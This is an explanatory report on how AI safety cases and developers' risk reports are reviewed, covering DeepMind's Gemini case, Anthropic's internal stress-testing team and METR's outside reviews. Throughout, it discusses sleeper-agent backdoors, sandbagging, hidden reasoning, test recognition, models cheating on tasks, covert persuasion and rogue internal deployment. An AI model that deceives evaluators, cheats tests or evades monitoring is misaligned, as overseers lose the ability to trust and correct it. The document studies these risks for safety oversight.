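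One of their cards concerns a drone whose makers claim it reliably detects nearby aircraft. According to the card, the drone's sensors may disagree in glare or partial cloud, and the drone took evasive action late in two of eight test flights. The card includes a proposed remedy, with the caveats that some airframes cannot use it and that a risk of missed aircraft remains. The engineers can work on a problem described this way.

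Counting resolved defeaters can give a misleading measure of progress. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one such count, the Baconian probability, which is the number of defeaters resolved out of the number found. A case with 18 of its 20 defeaters resolved scores 18|20, whether the last two are trivial or fatal to the argument. A developer can also improve the score by adding easy defeaters and resolving them. Gohar and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "defeater hacking" and concede that their cards do not prevent it.

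### Weighing the evidence

Evidence can fit a claim without supporting it, because the same evidence might have appeared if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want reviewers to compare the two possibilities. They trace the idea to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Good's measure of the weight of evidence is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where C is the claim, E is the evidence, and P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The fraction inside the brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the evidence is just as likely either way and should change nobody's mind. A popular alternative, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, uses the same two probabilities:

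[ P(E | C) − P(E | not C) ] / [ P(E | C) + P(E | not C) ]

It gives zero for worthless evidence, a positive number for evidence in favour of the claim and a negative number for evidence against it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer is 80 percent sure a model lacks the ability to cover its tracks. The model then fails a test of that ability, which is the reassuring result. A model without the ability would fail with probability 0.95. The reviewer thinks a model with the ability would fail with probability 0.60, because the testers might prompt it badly or it might deliberately underperform. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58. The reviewer's initial 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying by the ratio gives about 6.3 to 1, or 86 percent. The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure of support is about 0.23.

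So the result has raised the reviewer's confidence by only six percentage points, though it sounds like strong evidence. If a capable model would have failed only 5 percent of the time, the ratio would be 19, and the same result would have raised that confidence to almost 99 percent. The difference depends entirely on how often a capable model would fail, which is the hardest figure to estimate.

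More tests help only if they measure different things. DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness, but the reviewers found that nine of them checked whether the model would notice that it had to edit a configuration file to finish its task, so they counted only about three distinct tests. If each independent test multiplied the reviewer's odds by 1.58, an invented figure, eleven would raise the reviewer's confidence from 80 percent to about 99.8 percent. Three would raise it only to about 94 percent, leaving about 37 times as much doubt.

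Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues graded the evidence in words instead of publishing such figures, because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the tests too interdependent. Their five-step scale ran from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini did badly on the abilities DeepMind had tested, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use.

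The two reviewers who did the weighing thought it had forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, but that "the outputs were not directly useful". They recommend it only if time permits. Bloomfield and Rushby had given similar advice, and they too prefer rough grades such as low, medium and high in most cases. Practitioners seem even more sceptical. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of putting numbers on confidence in a safety case and one had a positive view.

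Small doubts about each part of an argument can add up to a large doubt about the whole, which can be easy to miss when confidence is stated only in words. Barrett, Fox and colleagues took a fragment of an AI safety case with seven parts, all of which had to be true, and calculated that someone would need to be 99.3 percent sure of each part to be 95 percent sure of the whole (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). If someone were 95 percent sure of each part, they would be only about 70 percent sure of the whole. A full safety case has many more than seven parts, which would lower confidence further, although independent lines of argument for the same claim could restore some of it.

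### Building counter-cases

A list of defeaters can look like many small faults, so a reviewer can show their combined effect by building a counter-case, a structured argument for a conclusion opposed to the developer's. This is easier than writing the original case, because one strong defeater may be enough to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the job to a separate team, but they warn that a team working entirely on its own may produce objections irrelevant to the developer's argument.

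The reviewers of DeepMind's argument wrote three counter-cases to accompany it, whereas the "risk case" that the Ministry of Defence rejected was meant to replace the safety case. In all three, the reviewers argue that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion that Gemini could not cause severe harm. They do not try to prove that it will.

One counter-case contains six arguments about the tests, any of which could undermine DeepMind's claim if it is strong enough. One is that a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, which DeepMind had acknowledged but not ruled out. A model aware enough to scheme might hide that awareness from its testers, so failing an awareness test is weak evidence that it lacks awareness. The counter-case also includes the findings that nine of the eleven awareness tests measured much the same thing and that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully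 support DeepMind's claim.

Another counter-case challenges DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. AI agents work faster than people and can produce more than anyone can read, and a reviewer who sees good work every day may stop looking carefully. DeepMind's own results support this objection, since models in one of its tests swayed people's decisions undetected between 35 and 56 percent of the time.

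In the remaining counter-case, the reviewers argue that testing the model is never enough without evidence about the company. They ask who controls changes to the model after testing, whether the model could tamper with the software that tests it, and who could stop a release despite commercial pressure.

The counter-cases are most persuasive where they are most specific. For example, DeepMind could soon address the objection that its awareness tests are not varied enough by writing more varied ones. The counter-case on tests also includes the argument that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can demonstrate by testing from the outside. DeepMind could do much less about this. The argument may well be true, but it would defeat every safety case that relies on such tests, however good they were, so a decision-maker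 learns little from it about Gemini in particular.

### DeepMind's response

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. It revised its safety framework on 17 April 2026, according to its list of versions, about a week before the review came out. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, describes an added threshold for stealth and situational awareness, meant to catch harm that is "significant but not severe". The threshold is relevant to one of the reviewers' questions, why DeepMind had offered no assurance about lesser harms. DeepMind may have seen a draft of the review before revising the framework, but no public evidence links the review to the revision.

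Google DeepMind has since included a section on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk assessment of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026).

### Whether the structure helps

The review contains a rough comparison between its structured methods and simply reading the case carefully. Before the structured work began, each team member read the case alone and wrote down their doubts. Together, these notes already contained many of the problems that the team later developed at length, and the team could already see that the case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI, testing and safety engineering found more problems.

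This is weak evidence that the next several weeks were unnecessary, because the team had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before and probably read the case with those methods in mind. The notes were also only a list of suspicions. The team needed longer to establish that nine of the eleven awareness tests overlapped, or that DeepMind had used only part of a paper it cited, and these findings would be the hardest for DeepMind to dismiss.

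The team also failed to follow up several significant points during the structured work, and noticed this when it returned to its early notes at the end. For example, DeepMind had asked whether the model could scheme but not how likely it was to try. It had also treated scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, although a model might manage it some of the time. Reviewing the tree claim by claim can draw reviewers' attention away from questions the tree doesn't cover.

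The reviewers conclude that the structured method enabled them to find important concerns. They are not neutral, since Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, helped invent Assurance 2.0. A proper test would give two equally experienced teams the same safety case and the same number of hours, but teach the method to only one. Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports the modest view that experienced readers find many of the problems quickly, and that the structure helps them turn a suspicion into an objection the developer has to answer.

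Doing the quick reading first could also save time. The reviewers write that, with closer contact, they could have rejected DeepMind's case on grounds they discovered very early. They would then have asked for the missing system description and risk analysis before spending more time on the details.

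## Teams inside the company that attack its own claims

The outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case never found out which decision DeepMind wanted it to support, but an employee could have asked the people who wrote it. This access is the obvious advantage of having a developer's own staff do the review. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team is the best-documented example of such an internal team.

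Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team looks for flaws in the work of the people who test the company's models and build the safeguards. It does this before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do with a model. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader called it a "second line of defense", the first being the people whose work it checks.

The team also does research on "model organisms", AI models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehavior, as biologists study disease in laboratory mice. For example, its "sleeper agents" put security flaws into code when the prompt gave the date as the following year, and training them to be harmless did not remove this behavior.

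Such models can expose a bad safety argument. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because it received safety training and then behaved well in tests. A sleeper agent could meet both conditions if no test indicated that the year had changed. By the same reasoning, a model that its makers know to be dangerous would count as safe, so the developer needs a better argument.

### How the job is set up

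An internal team needs permission to question the whole argument. If the chatbot's developer had asked its stress-testers only whether the evidence supported the two sub-claims, they could have approved the case without mentioning that someone might steal the model. Anthropic's current policy sets a fairly broad scope, calling for "comprehensive internal feedback" on each Risk Report. But the procedure does not assign the job to the Stress-Testing Team or any other named group, so Anthropic could reassign it without amending the policy.

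The decision-makers receive this feedback along with the report, and the board sees it later, which makes it harder for the report's writers to hide an objection. However, the writers and their critics both work for the chief executive, who also makes the decision. Anthropic's arrangement would probably fail the British defence test for in-house auditors, which requires independence up to board level.

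Insiders have better access than almost any outsider. Anthropic promises to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. In the chatbot example, an internal reviewer might also find the messages in which the testers decided to drop the textbook questions. An outsider would not know to ask for those messages.

Timing is more difficult. Anthropic now reviews the risks of a new model before its own staff start using it widely, but this review is much shorter than a full one and is mostly discussion among the main people involved. Most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi (2026) welcomes the early review but points out that internal use may be the most dangerous stage. If so, the main review should come before that stage.

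A critic also needs protection from the colleagues whose work they criticise. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches of its policy. Staff can report anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

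Most of these protections are designed for someone who reports a broken rule, but a stress-tester is more likely to find that colleagues followed every rule and still produced a bad argument. The policy gives stress-testers no explicit right to publish a dissent, although Anthropic asks its external reviewers to publish their findings.

### The review of the 2025 sabotage report

The team's most public piece of work is its review of a report on sabotage, which Anthropic wrote in 2025 as practice for later safety cases. Sabotage here means misaligned actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model might tamper with safety research, for instance, or poison the data used to train its successors. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible", and based this on three claims:

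- The model is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic then went through nine routes to catastrophe and argued that the risk from each was low.

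It admitted several weaknesses in this argument. For the second claim, it had tested the model's skill at sabotage in three ways, but was not highly confident that any of them had drawn out the model's full ability. It also relied on reading the model's written reasoning, although training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information there. For the third claim, it relied mainly on an audit of the model's behaviour, and thought the audit had probably missed or misdescribed some significant traits.

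Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review. Anthropic gave the team the full text, including the passages removed from the public version, and asked whether removing them was appropriate. Bowman (2025), one of the report's authors, said in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team had access to all the information the authors had. The team checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results.

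Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the internal review and one by METR in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the announcement of the report. Both sets of reviewers agreed with the report's assessment of the risk, but they disagreed with some of its framing, doubted some of its arguments and evidence, and suggested improvements for future reports. The authors largely agreed with the reviewers but did not accept every concern. They thought that more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but published without waiting for consensus.

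This was sensible. If Anthropic had insisted on agreement, reviewers who disagreed would have been holding up a project that had already taken colleagues several months, and they might well have given way. But the announcement doesn't list the concerns that the authors rejected or explain why they rejected them. A defence project would have had to record both.

Anthropic sent out its main draft on 20 August 2025 and finished the report on 26 October. The edits made in response to the reviews mostly clarified the existing situation and did not add new safeguards. The process had larger effects beyond the report. Bowman and colleagues write that the drafting and the two reviews led them to revise their threat models substantially. The work also supported changes to training meant to make the models' written reasoning more faithful. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the Stress-Testing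 Team.

Outsiders deserve some of the credit for the changes to training. Anthropic's staff had misunderstood one another about the training pressure on the model's written reasoning, and this became clear only when METR asked about it. The internal team had the same information as those who wrote the report but hadn't thought to ask about it.

The two reviews were not fully independent. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists a draft of the internal review among the materials METR received, so the reviews' agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two separately formed opinions.

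Part of the evidence was also close to the internal reviewers' own research. Anthropic argued that its audit would have caught a serious problem because its methods had caught deliberately misaligned models in two exercises. The Stress-Testing Team specialises in such models, so it was well qualified to judge this evidence but may have been a little too ready to trust it.

The reviewers also could not delay the release of Opus 4, which had come out in May. Anthropic had already decided the model was below the threshold at which its policy would require a case of this kind. The exercise was a good way to learn how to run a review, but it provides little evidence of how the team would behave if its objections could cost the company money.

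### The reviews of 2026

Anthropic continued to share its risk reports with the team in 2026, including the redacted passages of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and, in April, those of its report on Mythos Preview. According to METR (2026), the team drafted a review of the Opus 4.6 report, which Anthropic shared with METR.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a review of its draft Risk Report by one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes to assess whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew.

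Claude called the draft candid and largely faithful, but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some test material had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less detailed account.

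Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report anyway. The review took less than half an hour, but it came too late to have its full effect on the text.

An AI reviewer can compare a draft with far more internal material than an employee could read in the same time. But the report that Mythos 5 reviewed was partly about whether Anthropic's models are secretly misaligned. If Mythos 5 itself were, its review would be among the least trustworthy evidence in the report. It acknowledged this conflict of interest in the review's opening lines.

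Claude's review also disclosed a dispute among Anthropic's staff over the company's decision to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Claude wrote that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It would be more useful to have the losing side's reasons in their own words.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The group can recommend safeguards without anyone having tried to prove the safety argument wrong, though its members may argue fiercely in private.

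In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to overrule the group, which would make the group's advice binding. This would help if the members were willing to say no, but it would also give the leadership a stronger reason to appoint people who rarely do.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. The same month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. The quality of an advisory group's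 review depends on the evidence it receives, so it matters a great deal who now does the Preparedness team's work.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, which the company has since revised, a model that had reached a capability threshold could go on general release only after an internal corporate governance body found the safety case adequate.

Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team, by contrast, challenges the argument but cannot block a release. Separating this job from the release decision makes sense because whoever decides must weigh the benefits of a release as well as its dangers, while a challenger can spend all their time on what might be wrong. But the people with the power to refuse a release can ignore the challenger.

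### Appointed critics and sincere ones

Psychologists and management researchers have studied whether it helps to appoint someone to disagree. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk, combined laboratory experiments on different ways to advise a decision-maker. In the simplest, an expert makes a recommendation that nobody challenges. In devil's advocacy, a critic attacks the recommendation. In dialectical inquiry, someone also prepares a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate.

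Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice, but found no clear overall advantage for dialectical inquiry. This modestly favours starting with a list of defeaters and building a full argument for the opposite conclusion only if there is time.

Organised conflict can also strain working relationships. In a 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, groups of business students made better recommendations when they used either of two forms of organised conflict than when they sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again. Stress-testers have to keep working with the people they criticise, so they may soften their objections.

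In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared appointed devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking in the rest of the group. Devil's advocates who argued for the same position had less effect, and tended to make people think of more reasons for what they already believed. In one experiment, sincere dissent worked better even when the group knew the devil's advocate privately held the assigned view.

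A short laboratory task is very different from a months-long review of a safety case, so these results are only a rough guide. They suggest that a company should choose people who already doubt its conclusion instead of assigning whoever is free to argue against it. It could find them by asking candidates to write down their own estimate of the risk before they read the draft. But even a sincere sceptic may lose some influence once colleagues see the objections as part of the sceptic's job.

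An objector's sincerity probably matters less when anyone can check the objection. The overlap among DeepMind's awareness tests, for example, would be just as real if a devil's advocate had pointed it out. Sincerity matters more for a judgement such as whether a risk is "low" or "very low", because colleagues then have to decide how seriously to take the objector's unease.

### The case for insiders and against them

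Much of what a reviewer needs to know about a company isn't written down. Bowman says most of the last several months of work on the sabotage report went into gathering information, which meant talking to hundreds of people. The questions included who would notice if the model did something strange, whom that person would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. The work also uncovered a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, although it affected the argument about two or three of the routes to catastrophe. An outsider could ask the same questions but would need far more time to find the right people.

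One obvious objection to relying on insiders is that they have a financial stake in the company. Anthropic requires that individual external reviewers have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Its own employees depend on it for their salaries, and those who own shares would fail the first condition. The financial incentive favours approving a release, because holding back a model has a certain and immediate cost, while a catastrophe that could ruin shareholders is unlikely to follow from any one release.

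Loyalty can also favour honest review, since many people join safety teams because they are worried about AI. Publishing reviews under the reviewers' names, as Anthropic did in 2025, gives reviewers a reputation to protect outside the company. That helps only if the company keeps publishing the reviews.

Shared assumptions are harder to deal with because they affect honest people too. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web notes that Anthropic had not considered these platforms a source of risk in its February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The staff presumably saw the platforms as part of how they built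 models and didn't consider that an attacker could get in through them.

Outsiders might easily have missed the problem too. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so a reviewer would have found no record in the usual place. But an outsider might have asked who could use the models without the filters, a question insiders may have thought they had already answered.

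## What outside reviews of developers' risk reports found

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published at least five reviews of Anthropic's arguments about risk. Each time, METR accepted that the risk was low, but it often disputed Anthropic's reasons. Anthropic seems to have commissioned all five by choice, since its policy seldom requires an outside review.

### When Anthropic must commission a review

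In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it is working towards regular, public outside review of its Risk Reports. It calls this an experiment, since there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. But the July 2026 version of the policy requires Anthropic to commission a review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Either of two developments would count:

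- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding test. Suppose that in a normal year a developer trains with three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, it would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

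In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if progress kept its usual pace only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that in this case the old trend might well continue.

A report counts as significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition.

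The trigger is narrow because both conditions must hold. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon but had not crossed the research threshold would not require an outside review, however much of the report Anthropic removed. A model that could replace every researcher at the company would not require one either, as long as the public report contained enough for readers to judge the argument.

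The second exemption makes some sense, because anyone can criticise an argument when the evidence is public. But members of the public cannot question Anthropic's staff, and METR learned some of the most important things in its reviews by asking questions. The weakness of the first condition is that it depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about how capable its model is, which is one of the claims an outside reviewer would most want to check.

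An April 2026 amendment made the arrangement less dependent on management. The Trust can now request a public or private review of all or part of a Risk Report, though it has no duty to do so, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

Anthropic must send the report to the reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have made their decision. Anthropic hopes to move towards having outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

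The reviewers must address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, which of its main claims they dispute, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also assess the redactions, including whether the missing material matters to any of their disagreements. At least one reviewer must see each section, but Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers, so it could comply without any outsider reading the whole argument.

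### The 2025 sabotage report

METR's first review, in October 2025, covered the pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team also examined. Anthropic had judged the risk from that model very low and extended the conclusion to Opus 4.1 and some future models.

METR received the full text of the report, samples from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence the company had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a higher threshold for autonomy. METR also listed the assumptions it expected to rely on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. For example, it asked whether anyone had ever seen the model deliberately underperform in tests, and whether training had penalised it for writing about deception in its reasoning.

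A company could answer such a list carelessly or dishonestly, so METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. It interviewed only one before publication. That employee's account was not substantially inconsistent with the answers, which is mildly reassuring at best.

METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue created real uncertainty about one of the claims but did not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue probably would have. METR agreed with Anthropic about all nine routes to catastrophe and found no critical issues, but three significant issues remained.

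Anthropic thought that if Opus 4 had a deceptive motive, it would have to work out how to hide it without using its written reasoning, and would be very unlikely to succeed. METR replied that the model might not need to work this out. Training might have taught it to leave certain thoughts out of its written reasoning, just as people who have learned not to swear in front of their grandparents do not have to plan this before each visit.

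METR also raised evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If Opus 4 had learned to recognise tests without writing about them, it could behave well in them and differently elsewhere. Anthropic relied heavily on such tests to argue that the model had no dangerous goals.

The remaining significant issue was that Anthropic did not make clear how it had rated the complexity of the actions a model would need to take to sabotage safety research or poison later models' training data. METR pointed out that the difficulty of doing either probably depends on the company's precautions. With no precautions, current models might conceivably succeed.

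Several of the minor issues concerned evidence that was consistent with a claim but didn't support it. Anthropic had noted that Opus 4 was easy to jailbreak (users could trick it into bypassing its restrictions) and took this as a sign that it could not carry out very complex plans. METR thought the two were almost unrelated; a model that is easy to trick may still be able to carry out such plans.

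METR was also unimpressed by the exercises in which auditors had caught deliberately misaligned models. The bad behaviour in those models was broad, common and easy to trigger, so the exercises provided little evidence that auditors would catch something rare or subtle.

Anthropic made many changes in response to METR's review. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. The most important correction concerned the training pressure on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic had called negligible until METR asked for details. This correction made METR's concern about hidden motives more serious, because a model could learn to hide its motives under this kind of pressure.

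Anthropic gave METR its estimates of how much more computation, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, but METR could not directly verify them. These estimates mattered to the argument that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessors.

### Claude Opus 4.6

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic sent METR a second sabotage report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR returned a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic had revised the report by 3 March. METR then released a review of each version.

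METR recommends reading its first review because it assesses Anthropic's report as METR originally received it. Other reviewers should also publish their assessments of the original report. If METR had published only its opinion of the revised report, outsiders could not have known how many faults Anthropic's own checks had missed.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions. METR had two major objections but again agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

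METR's first concern was that Anthropic's tests might not have been sensitive enough to detect dangerous goals. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from its assessment, but METR was "uncertain" about this claim. METR expected that models could recognise the artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how recognising them affected the model's behaviour.

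METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its software and how it detected cheating since testing Opus 4.5. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than a tenth of its runs. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but Anthropic's assessment had missed some of the misbehaviour METR knew about. METR concluded that there might be other undetected misbehaviour, some of it worse.

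The second major objection was that Anthropic had done little to establish the limits of what the model could do. It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared this with the model's system card, Anthropic's longer published document on the model's abilities and tests. According to the card, three of the 16 had at first said that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

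METR was unsure how much the follow-up had pressured the people Anthropic went back to. They may have misunderstood the question the first time. But the procedure clearly shows the same confirmation bias as the chatbot example, where the developer rechecked only the unwelcome results. If Anthropic had also gone back to the people who first answered no, some of them might have moved toward yes.

Anthropic sometimes settled an objection by answering it privately. METR had worried that some training tasks might reward the model for seeking power. Anthropic had scanned the tasks for such rewards, and now shared more of the results. It also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

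In another answer, Anthropic said that its experiments on the model's skill at secret sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated that skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the other experiments.

For the March version, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue was that Anthropic had considered only reinforcement learning as a likely source of dangerous goals, when other training stages might also produce them. METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's usual training methods were relatively unlikely to produce such goals.

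Anthropic could fix unclear claims and missing reasoning in a few weeks of editing, but both major objections remained unresolved. It would probably have needed new experiments to answer them.

### Automated research in the February report

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also covered the danger that AI might automate research and development, speeding up progress in a field such as weapons or AI itself enough to threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low.

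METR's May review of this section is its harshest. METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

Anthropic had again used a survey of its staff. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

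A better survey could fix those problems, but METR also found a gap in the argument itself. AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate research fully. If AI replaced nobody at a laboratory but let each researcher do the work of three, every employee could truthfully say in a survey that the model cannot replace them, even as the laboratory reached dangerous capabilities long before anyone had prepared for them.

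METR nevertheless accepted that the risk was very low, because more evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do this kind of research, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated an important field.

METR updated its review to account for the amendments it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Even with those amendments, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

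An inadequate argument for a true conclusion is still a problem, because Anthropic will need to make the same kind of argument about the next model. A small survey that gave the right answer for Opus 4.6 could easily give the same answer for a dangerous model.

### The August 2026 report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next full Risk Report. The lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), used only Anthropic's internal version of the report as evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only small changes after hearing its comments. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized the review as questioning the report's methods while affirming that the risk was low.

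The section they reviewed was considerably more elaborate than its predecessors. Anthropic's pilot report rested on three general claims, and its report on Opus 4.6 on four. The case on misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026) has eight, two of them divided further. One of the new claims is that Anthropic has thought of enough routes to harm for the analysis to be sufficient. The report's own list of limitations now includes the possibilities that models recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than Anthropic believes. METR had been raising both doubts since 2025, though Anthropic may have reached them independently.

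The other review, published on 5 November, again covered automated research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic had reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products. The company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it had doubled the speed.

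METR had much more evidence this time. It received the private version of the report and extensive other internal data as part of a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the published version of that assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

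This disagreement is milder than the one in May, but it could have larger practical consequences. Anthropic's policy has one threshold for automated research, which also defines a highly capable model. If Anthropic concluded that its models had crossed it, one of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review would be met. For models above the threshold, Anthropic also plans to do ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and to keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of trouble.

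A threshold like this is useful only if the company notices when it has been crossed. Anthropic acknowledges that this one has been hard to define, and it revised the definition a week before the date the report covers. METR published its view nearly four months after that date. If METR was right, the warning had been due since at least mid-July.

### Building an argument from scratch

Anthropic chose the claims and the routes to harm that METR examined in these five reviews. METR could object that a route was missing, as it did in May, but it spent most of its effort on the argument Anthropic had presented.

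METR took a different approach in its Frontier Risk Report, published the same month. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had set the goal of assessing, across the whole industry, the near-term risk of people losing control of frontier AI systems, and the Frontier Risk Report was a pilot for that assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

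METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers "rogue deployment", in which AI agents that a company uses internally run inside it without its knowledge or permission. METR grouped its findings under means, motive and opportunity, which cover what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether the company's controls would give them the chance.

The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine confidential evidence about how they keep their agents under control. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which confidential evidence METR could disclose in the public report, but they had no editorial control over that report.

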